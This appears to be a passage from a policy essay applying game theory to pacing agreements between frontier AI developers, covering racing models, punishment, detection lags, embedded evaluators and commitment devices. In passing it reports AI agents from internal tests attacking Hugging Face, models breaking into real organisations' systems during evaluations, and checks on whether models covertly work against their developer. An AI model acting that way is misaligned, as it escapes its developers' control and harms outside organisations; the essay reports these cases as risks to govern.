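- A firm's profit at any moment is exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α greater than β. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β.
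- *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. It must exceed α − β.

Development itself costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down. Pausing doesn't remove existing danger, so a firm that stops above the threshold stays exposed until safety research catches up.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever at speed *g*, they face no danger and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). Per unit of current profit, that is worth

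*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but so does the distance to the threshold. Call the value of this *R*. Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising danger into a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly *R*:

effective hazard = 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β).

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). This lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the two firms get by racing instead of pacing.

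The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. Slowing from full speed to *g* costs the leader growth at the rate (1 − *g*)α. When both firms slow down, each recovers part of this loss because its rival takes less business from it. A leader that slows alone recovers nothing, so the danger must be larger for slowing to be worthwhile.

The cutoffs lie (1 − *g*)β apart. The more each firm's progress reduces the other's profits, the wider the range of danger levels in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

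Fudenberg and Koh's worked example has α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Fudenberg and Koh make the hazard proportional to *D* and choose the slope so that the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range. Pacing together is then worth 0.4 and racing together is worth 0.3448, so both firms prefer pacing together, but racing together is also stable.

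### A leader that slows down alone

Fudenberg and Koh use an example with one firm slightly ahead to show why racing persists. The leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and nobody is in danger during that time.

Whether the leader gains from slowing down depends on what the firms do once the follower catches up. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again without its lead, and slowing down gives it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start would have given it 0.3448, so it is better off not slowing down. If both firms instead pace once they are level, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the leader a payoff of about 0.370, which makes slowing down the better choice.

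The leader can't tell by watching whether the follower will stop racing once it catches up, because the follower develops at full speed until then in either case. Developing more slowly would make the leader wait longer, and so make waiting less attractive. The follower's speed is therefore poor evidence that it intends to race forever, although it is bound to look that way to the leader.

On these figures, the leader risks 1.5 percent of its value to gain about 7 percent. Slowing down is better for the leader than racing forever if it thinks the follower is at least roughly 17 percent likely to pace, which is much less confidence than the stag hunt required. The threshold is low largely because the lead is small. With a lead of 0.20 instead of 0.10, it rises to 48 percent under the same formulas. With a lead above about 0.29, the leader wouldn't slow down immediately even if it were certain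 that the follower would pace. An agreement to pace is therefore easiest to start between near equals, and one developer pulling ahead can prevent it even if the danger stays the same.

Above the upper cutoff, the leader no longer needs to trust its rival to hold back. Even if the rival always races, the leader gains by pacing for a while before racing again, because the danger it avoids outweighs the ground it loses. Constant racing by both firms is therefore no longer stable.

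Even there, pacing can allow a firm to run ahead of safety. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety research advances at 0.9 and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff. A leader that starts above the threshold does best to race a little further before it pauses and lets its rival catch up. If safety is far enough behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the firm would still be exposed to disaster throughout the wait. Companies that put off pacing until they are well past the threshold may no longer want to pace.

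### Why low risk forces racing

Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so the two firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma and neither would gain from an agreement. The public may still lose heavily, but its losses don't affect the firms' profits.

If *R* is greater than *P*, no punishment can make a firm regret leaving the agreement. Suppose the firms start level and one of them races forever. Its rival can't go faster, so the racing firm is always at the frontier and faces the same danger as if both were racing. Its profits are at least as high too, because a slower rival can only raise them. It therefore gets at least *R* whatever its rival does.

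Fudenberg and Koh go further and show that, at low risk, if the firms discount the future heavily enough, the only subgame-perfect outcome is for both to race forever. The condition is that *r* plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). With α = 2 and β = 1, this threshold is 5, so *r* would have to be above 4.5 instead of 3. If firms are more patient than that, some arrangement other than constant racing might be sustainable, but permanent pacing still isn't.

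Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. When safety advances quickly, a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous. But a pacing firm also gives up less growth, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect is at least as strong under their assumptions about the hazard. The result is easiest to see with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, because the effective hazard is then 0.9 at every speed. With the profit figures from the example, only racing is stable when *g* is below 0.1, both racing and pacing are stable from 0.1 to 0.55, and racing by both firms is no longer stable above 0.55.

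The result is different when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance. As *g* approaches 1, the extra profit and the extra danger from racing then shrink at the same rate, so neither comes to far outweigh the other. This is why, as found earlier, racing can remain stable when safety research is almost as fast as development. With the example's profit figures, racing remains stable as long as each extra unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard.

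The same result gives developers a second reason to fund safety research, which lowers the danger and also reduces what each developer gives up by keeping to an agreement. However, Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as fixed, so no firm in their model can use a slowdown to raise it. If developers spent part of the time gained on safety work, as Amodei proposes, pacing would be worth more than the model implies.

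Patience helps sustain restraint only when the danger grows as the race continues. A patient firm cares more about the later part of the race, when the frontier is far above the threshold and the hazard is highest. If the hazard is constant, the later part is no worse than the start, so the discount rate doesn't affect the comparison between racing and restraint.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

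The grim trigger also works in this model. Both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and both race forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the firms start level on the threshold, this sustains permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm at every capability level they will pass through. There is no counterpart to the 0.4 in the repeated table, because each firm sees a breach and responds at once, leaving no round in which a cheat can collect its 8.

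This result holds for a broad range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Within that limit, a firm facing a racing rival always loses more profit by holding back than it gains in safety, so the threat to race is credible. The hazard has no upper limit in the worked example, but the threat is still credible because both firms racing is an equilibrium from every position.

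The threat of punishment is believable as long as each firm decides alone, but the two together might decide not to carry it out. In the worked example, just after a small breach, carrying out the punishment gives each firm a payoff of about 0.345, while forgetting the breach and going back to pacing would give each about 0.4. The innocent firm loses as much from the punishment as the guilty one and faces the same risk of disaster.

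Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object to such punishments on these grounds. If players can negotiate before the game, they can also negotiate after a breach, and the cheater will propose overlooking it. Once everyone expects the others to agree, cheating goes unpunished. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A would get 8 once and 6 in every later round, which is better than 6 in every round, however patient A is.

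Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter condition than subgame perfection. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if both players never strictly prefer the same one of its continuations to another. The grim trigger fails this condition because both players prefer the continuation in which they cooperate to the one in which they punish.

What passes in the prisoner's dilemma is a penance. Suppose A races while B restrains itself. In the next round A must restrain itself while B races, and then both go back to restraint. In the running numbers:

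- Cheating gains A 2 now (8 instead of 6) and costs it 4 in the next round (2 instead of 6). It doesn't pay if δ is at least 0.5.
- Refusing the penance gains A 1 (3 instead of 2), but A then owes it again in the following round, which costs another 4. Refusing doesn't pay if δ is at least 0.25.
- B gets 8 during the penance and 6 under mutual restraint, so it has no reason to let A off.

This requires slightly more patience than the grim trigger, 0.5 rather than 0.4, but the victim wants to carry out the punishment. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) had already shown that, in the prisoner's dilemma generally, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, using punishments that always profit the punisher.

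Agreements are harder to sustain in some other games. Farrell and Maskin's general condition is that each player must face a possible punishment that leaves it worse off than the agreement does, even if it responds as selfishly as it can, and leaves the other player at least as well off as the agreement does. In 2019, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a mistaken step in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions (*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*). The arithmetic of the penance above doesn't depend on that proof and can be checked by hand.

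When two firms fix prices, their deal can be only so unequal if each must be able to punish the other for cheating without hurting itself. Farrell and Maskin calculate that each firm must get almost a third of the joint profits if they compete on price, but only about a ninth if they compete on quantity. A firm with a smaller share has too little to lose for its partner to punish it without also hurting itself. AI developers are not fixing prices, but the same difficulty would arise in an agreement that gave a laggard very little. The laggard might sign because it had no better option, and the others might then be unable to discipline it.

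For AI, the penance rewards the victim with a turn at racing alone, which the agreement was supposed to prevent. If both developers have the same payoffs, the victim will be willing to punish, since a payoff high enough to tempt A into cheating is also high enough to tempt B into punishing. But if B takes the danger more seriously and values racing alone at 5 instead of 8, B loses by punishing A, and A knows it. The developer that fears disaster most therefore makes the least credible threats. An agreement could avoid this by requiring the cheater to compensate its victim with money or access to its models.

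In the main pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms' behaviour depends only on where each of them and the safety threshold currently stand, not on past violations. This equilibrium therefore doesn't use the grim trigger. If A breaks away, it may race a little further, but then it pauses while B develops at full speed to catch up. Once they are level, both wait for safety research if they are still above the threshold, then pace together again. A loses the lead it gained by cheating, and B doesn't have to start an endless race to punish it.

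B also has an incentive to go through with this, because catching up raises its profits and letting A keep the lead would leave it worse off. Its sprint doesn't endanger anyone, since in this model the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. Farrell and Maskin's test doesn't formally apply here, because it is for games that repeat exactly, but their objection is much weaker in this case.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, in Gan's model of three labs, a disaster can begin at any of them, so a follower that speeds up does add to the danger. That seems more realistic for accidents such as an escaped swarm of agents, which a company slightly behind the frontier could also cause. Second, restraint can survive only a small breach. If A has run too far above the threshold before B can respond, waiting is no longer worth it for either firm, and under the same strategy both race.

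### Where the assumptions may fail

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms hold the same correct view of the danger, which real developers do not. Gan's main calibration puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent, while the surveys of AI researchers put it at 5 to 10 percent. Measured as cumulative hazard over the whole period, Gan's figure is 13 to 27 times as large. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the upper cutoff is only twice the lower one, so three well-informed developers could easily place themselves in three different regions.

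As in the stag hunt, a single developer that takes the danger lightly can cause a race. If A puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.4, B races, and A races too because 0.9 is below the upper cutoff of 1. Fudenberg and Koh don't model disagreement, but their cutoffs suggest this result. Even if A were much more frightened, it could do little from second place, because slowing down there wouldn't lower the frontier. Evidence that both companies accept about the danger may therefore help an agreement more than a harsher penalty would.

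A common rule also reduces risk by less if the estimated danger is lower. In Gan's alternative calibration, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The model also assumes that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but a company might expect to survive one or be rescued. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9 and each firm expects to keep a share *s* of its value after a disaster. Each firm then acts as if the hazard were only 0.9(1 − *s*). If *s* is above about 44 percent, this effective hazard falls below the lower cutoff of 0.5 and pacing can't last. The model therefore gives much more reason to expect restraint over disasters that would destroy the companies themselves than over serious harms, such as a large cyberattack, that fall mainly on others.

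In the model, a lead is valuable and can last forever, but it never becomes so decisive that the other firm can no longer respond. If the prize for reaching a decisive lead first were large enough, the *w* of the repeated game would matter again, and the threat of future racing would weaken however dangerous the race was.

Restraint is simpler between two firms than among several. If a third developer kept racing, the other two would be in the position of the leader that slows down alone. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their concept of renegotiation suits more than two players, because some players might make a side deal without the rest.

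In the middle region, racing and pacing are both stable, and the theory doesn't settle which happens. Judging by what they say, the leaders of several companies believe their companies are in this region. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from two months earlier, quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

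*Racing to Ruin* partly answers the question of which equilibrium firms reach. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and the danger comes only from advancing the technology, not from having it. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational, neither develops beyond the point at which the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from going further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, with nobody left to race against, will stop too. If such a point exists, racing forever is therefore not an equilibrium. The stopping rule probably explains why this result differs from the later model's. A rival knows what a firm that can never restart will do, whereas a pause tells it little about what the firm will do next month. Making the first step hard to reverse would help developers who want to start a slowdown.

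The conclusion changes when each firm would learn only after a delay that the other had stopped, and suspects that the other might be of a kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh show this in a setting where both firms would prefer to stop immediately if they could do it together. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational, because neither is sure that the other is. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

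Reaching a cooperative equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety either. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in part of the middle region, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. One races while the other waits, then they swap, and each keeps to its turn because breaking the pattern would lead to permanent racing. This requires a constant hazard above the threshold and firms patient enough that *r* plus the hazard is less than α, which rules out the worked example. In taking turns, the firms accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided. A self-enforcing agreement serves its members' interests, so an outsider judging one should look at the speed it permits as well as whether the members keep to it.

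Turn-taking, penance and catching up all require each firm to see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when progress stays hidden until a model is deployed, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival knows to respond.

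## Detecting a breach in time

Retaliation deters a cheat only if it comes soon enough. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, each developer learns at the end of every round what the other has done. Suppose instead that A can race for *k* rounds before B has any chance of finding out, and that B then finds out with probability *d*. The time between a breach and its discovery is the detection lag. A gets 8 a round until B discovers the breach and 3 a round from then on. If B never discovers it, A gets 8 forever. Under the grim trigger, complying is at least as good as cheating when

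6 ≥ 8 − 5*d*δᵏ, or *d*δᵏ ≥ 0.4.

The lag before discovery matters as much as the chance of discovery because the condition depends on that chance discounted over the lag. With δ at 0.9, certain discovery after eight rounds deters A about as well as a 48 percent chance of discovery after one round. If discovery takes nine rounds, A does better by cheating, even knowing that B will catch it.

The detection lag has to be shorter if cheating might produce an irreversible lead. Let *w* be the probability of gaining such a lead in each round of cheating, and suppose B is certain to find out after *k* rounds. The condition becomes [δ(1 − *w*)]ᵏ ≥ 0.4. If *w* is 0.1, the longest tolerable lag falls from eight rounds to four.

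### How long a lag pacing can survive

AI companies develop and use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals detect their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this lag to their model of two firms and a moving safety threshold. Each firm sees its own progress immediately, but its rival sees it only after a fixed lag *L*, when the firm deploys the model. In the model, profits and danger depend only on deployed models.

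Suppose both firms have been pacing at speed *g* and A secretly starts to race:

1. For a period *L*, nothing changes that B can see.
2. A then begins to deploy its faster models. B notices and starts racing too, but its own faster models take another *L* to reach the market.
3. During this second period, A's deployed models pull ahead. By the end of it A has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps, since both firms now develop at full speed.

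Let *B*(*L*) be the value of cheating in this way, counted from the moment A's first faster model comes out:

*B*(*L*) = ∫(0 to *L*) exp[−(*r* − α + β*g*)*s* − Λ(*s*)] d*s* + exp[β(1 − *g*)*L*] × ∫(*L* to ∞) exp[−(*r* − α + β)*s* − Λ(*s*)] d*s*

Λ(*s*) is the hazard that has built up after time *s*. The first integral covers the period when A's released models compete with a rival that still paces, and the second covers the race that follows. The factor in front of the second integral is the profit A gains from its lasting lead.

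Pacing forever is worth *P*(0) = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), as before. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
- If the effective hazard is at or above that cutoff and the hazard never reaches (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if *B*(*L*) ≤ *P*(0). This sets a longest tolerable lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. A firm that expects its rival to pace would do so too even if nobody were watching.

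With a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold and the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2), *P*(0) is 0.4 and the formula shrinks to

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *x*)/(1.5 + λ) + *x*/(2 + λ), where *x* = exp[−(1.5 + λ)*L*].

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives the longest tolerable lags, shown below. These lags are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula and are not reported in their paper. The formula's time units don't correspond to any calendar length, so the last column measures the size of the lead by how much higher A's later profits are than if both firms had raced from the start.

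| Hazard above the threshold | Longest tolerable lag | A's lasting profit advantage at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1 or more | Any | |

When the hazard falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, the tolerable lag falls to about a seventh of its former length. Developers who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how closely they need to watch each other. The least worried developer has the most to gain from cheating, so its rivals need to watch it most closely.

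Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which could shorten or remove the lag before a rival learns of that progress. But whatever the lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium in the weaker Nash sense, so an evaluator can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it.

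The model's assumption that a system is harmless until its developer releases it is plainly wrong for today's companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's internal tests. A secret race would therefore endanger rivals before they had any sign of it.

### Seeing a rival stop

Unlike a cheat, a developer that has slowed down wants its rivals to find out quickly. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay that averages 1/ω, so a larger ω means a shorter delay on average.

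When one firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing, which reduces the first firm's profits and means a disaster can still happen. The first firm gains only once the rival learns that it has stopped and stops too. If the rival takes long enough to find out, neither firm wants to stop first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster happens.

When the hazard λ is constant and greater than α, the news is too slow below the rate

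ω = *r*α/(λ − α + β).

Fudenberg and Koh's example has *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives 1/15, or an average delay of 15 time units. With a hazard of 1, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing about the stop before a disaster happens. Stopping first is still worthwhile at any shorter delay, because a race that never ends leads to certain disaster. As in the pacing model, greater danger makes firms willing to accept worse monitoring.

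If news arrives faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may hold out for a while. A firm that holds out gains at most the extra profit it can earn before it learns that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions, the expected overshoot (how far development runs past the point where fully informed firms would stop) shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in the news.

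Faster news can also do harm when each firm suspects that the other is a type that will never stop. Two rational firms can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Fast news helps a firm that stops first. But it makes stopping together harder to sustain, because a firm can keep racing past the date and stop only when it has confirmation that its rival kept its word. The sooner confirmation arrives, the less the firm loses by waiting for it.

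Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks the other is about 8 percent likely to be rational:

| Average delay | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| Above about 2.3 | Stop together on a known date, though racing forever is also an equilibrium |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Nothing: every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| Below about 0.56 | One firm can gain by stopping first |

Companies that trust each other this little could make matters worse by improving their monitoring only partway. With these numbers, however, the middle row disappears once each firm thinks the other is at least about 12 percent likely to be rational, so the trap matters only when trust is very low.

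### Why a pause leaves less and less time to respond

A monitoring system that is fast enough when a pause begins may be too slow a year later. In the two-state model described earlier, from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, both states stop capability research but continue safety research, so the gap between leader and follower stays the same. But compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarts after two years has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start of the pause, so it closes the gap faster than it could have then.

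Gan calls the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance its response window. The leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If inspectors report the breach within this window, the leader restarts and the two states race, but if they report it later, the follower has already gained the advantage it wanted.

In the worked example, complying is worth 2.5 to each state and a race is worth 1.0, while a breakout that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the state that breaks out. A state that breaks out therefore gains 0.7 if its rival doesn't respond and loses 1.5 if inspectors report the breach in time, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. The chance needed stays the same throughout the pause, but inspectors have less and less time to discover a breach.

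| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The findings column shows the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme if one existed. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 times this rate, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The window therefore has to be at least 6.9 months, and it falls below this at month 18.9. From then on, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both states would rather race than accept it.

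Gan finds that several changes would move that date. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when the rest of the planned 36-month pause is too short for a breakout to succeed. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart, the date moves to month 10.9.

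These dates rest on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the 75 percent scenario, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a state that did break out would have only a 32 percent chance of being discovered in time and would succeed about two times in three.

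Gan's payoffs and dates do not apply to companies, because companies differ from states. The shrinking window probably does apply, because a company that slows down will still receive the chips it has already ordered, and so will any rival tempted to cheat. Slower growth in compute would give both companies more time, but their long purchase contracts make slowing that growth expensive.

Companies may also start with shorter windows. Gan's follower needs 12 months to catch up because it relies mostly on copying. A follower equally far behind, but with as much compute as the leader and relying on its own research, would need only 4.4 months. An agreement between such rivals could not begin at the assumed cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost. Monitoring may well be cheaper between companies in the same country, where one evaluator can visit both and the same government has authority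 over them.

### What an outsider could check

Gan takes the idea of a verified pause from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters. Companies could adopt a version of this, but each check would miss something.

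| What to check | Who could check it | What a cheat could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Chip suppliers, data-centre operators, auditors | What the chips are doing |
| Training runs | Evaluators with access to the cluster's records | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Safety spending | Accountants, with technical help | Capability work labelled as safety |
| Internal deployment | Evaluators working inside the company | Systems that its staff keep from the evaluators |

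Counting chips is the least intrusive check but also the least informative. A developer uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so it could speed up development by shifting its existing chips to training. An agreement that limits development speed therefore needs records of how the developer uses its compute.

Safety spending is easy to promise but a poor measure of results, and a developer can keep a spending promise exactly while still racing. In Gan's calibration, half of what a lab ordinarily learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and quadrupling the share of compute for safety makes the lab learn only 1.5 times as fast.

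Internal deployment matters most when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A developer can then speed up development without releasing anything. Customers, suppliers and rivals may notice nothing, and only someone inside the company would see the change.

Whoever has access to the records must also understand them soon enough to respond. Gan cites a US government assessment of verification under START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms. The assessment separated collecting information from judging its significance and from having countermeasures ready in time. OpenAI's summer incident shows how a delay can arise between collecting information and judging its significance. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic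 scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In both companies, the evidence existed before anyone understood it. An outside evaluator would start with less knowledge of the company's systems, so it could easily take longer to understand the evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

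Outside evaluators used to test models before release, mostly with little access to the company's internal work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman went further and pledged to give evaluators employee-level access.

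Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The choice raised doubts about Accenture's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

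In October, Anthropic let in six METR researchers on much stronger terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels carry out narrow reviews and need its permission to publish.

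Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that large banks get teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Krell has some interest in recommending more security work, but his objection is sound. Six people with access to everything will still read only a small part of it, and could miss a breach in the rest.

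OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

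Thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since access that depends on the needs of each assessment is narrower than an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary industry agreement, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Detecting a breach of a pacing agreement depends as much on what evaluators look for as on how much they can see. Apollo will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. It could confirm all four even if OpenAI were developing at full speed. METR's researchers at Anthropic are better placed to notice a change of pace, but the companies have not agreed on a speed limit to judge it against.

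Rivals also need to learn of a breach soon enough to respond. Suppose OpenAI broke an agreement on the first day of a four-month assessment and its rivals found out only from the final report. If their response window were 4.4 months, as in Gan's case of equal compute, they would have less than two weeks left. The evaluator would shorten the lag far more by reporting breaches to the other members as soon as it confirmed them than by writing a longer report.

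*Who Can Say No?* objects that outside evaluators can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. This is a serious weakness if the evaluator is the only safeguard. It matters less in a self-enforcing agreement, where the rivals penalize a breach themselves and need the evaluator only for information.

### The price of openness

The more an inspection reveals, the more it can help a rival. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020), who think states seldom agree to limit their weapons because a state that is open enough to prove it is complying may also make itself less safe. For example, a state that lets inspectors count its missiles may also reveal their locations, which an enemy could use to target them.

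For AI companies, much of what is at stake is trade secrets. Anyone who can tell whether a training run breaks a speed limit will probably also learn something about how the company trains its models. Gan's cost of monitoring counts only resources and leaves this loss out, but the running payoff table can include it. Suppose openness costs each developer *s* a round for as long as the agreement lasts, and B is certain to discover a breach after *k* rounds. A then gets 6 − *s* a round by complying. By cheating it gets 8 − *s* a round until B finds out and 3 afterwards. Complying is at least as good when

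δᵏ ≥ 2/(5 − *s*).

With δ at 0.9, the longest tolerable lag in detecting a breach is eight rounds if openness doesn't lower developers' payoffs, six if it lowers them by 1 and three if it lowers them by 2. If it lowers them by 3, no lag is short enough, because the agreement is then worth no more to developers than the race. Suppose light inspections don't lower payoffs but take nine rounds to uncover a breach, while thorough ones take seven and lower payoffs by 1. Neither can sustain restraint. The light inspections exceed the eight-round limit. The thorough ones are faster, but they leave developers with less to lose if the agreement collapses, which reduces the limit to six rounds.

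The leader usually has the most secrets to lose. Leaks would also help its rivals catch up, leaving the leader less time to respond to a breach. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's work lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Inspections that spread the leader's methods would shorten it.

Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. An employee might be the first to reveal a secret speed-up, so this fear could delay detection even if the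 evaluators' formal access stayed the same.

The confidential evaluator suggested earlier would ease the trade-off, but rivals would have to accept its verdict without seeing the evidence, so its independence would matter more. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could judge both by the same standard. Each company would have to believe what METR said about the other's speed and trust METR with methods that the other would like to copy.

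## Commitment devices and penalties

An evaluator's verdict deters cheating only if the developer that cheated then loses something. In the repeated games above, the loss came from renewed racing, which can also hurt the developers that kept their word. A developer can instead arrange in advance to be penalized if it cheats.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up an option can strengthen a bargainer, provided the other side can see that the option is gone. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. A commitment device is an arrangement of this kind that gives a party more to lose if it later breaks a promise, which a statement of intent alone does not do.

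### What a developer can put at risk

| Device | What the developer loses on breach | Who triggers the loss | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable bond | The deposit | An evaluator or arbitrator | Not alone, once it has paid the money over |
| Contract with damages | Usually the amount its rival lost | A rival that sues, then a court | Only if the rival agrees |
| Exchange of hostages | Something valuable that the rival controls | The rival | Not while the rival controls it |
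| Charter and board | The executives' freedom to decide, or their jobs | Directors or trustees | Often, by changing the rules or the directors |
| Third-party veto | The training run or release | The outsider | Only by ending the contract behind it |
| Public reputation | The trust of staff, customers and officials | Anyone who notices | Largely, by rewording the promise first |

Enforcement depends partly on who receives a forfeited bond. If the money goes to charity, the developers may agree to overlook a breach. If it goes to the rival, the rival will insist on payment but will also have a reason to allege breaches that never happened. Someone who gains nothing either way should therefore decide whether a breach occurred.

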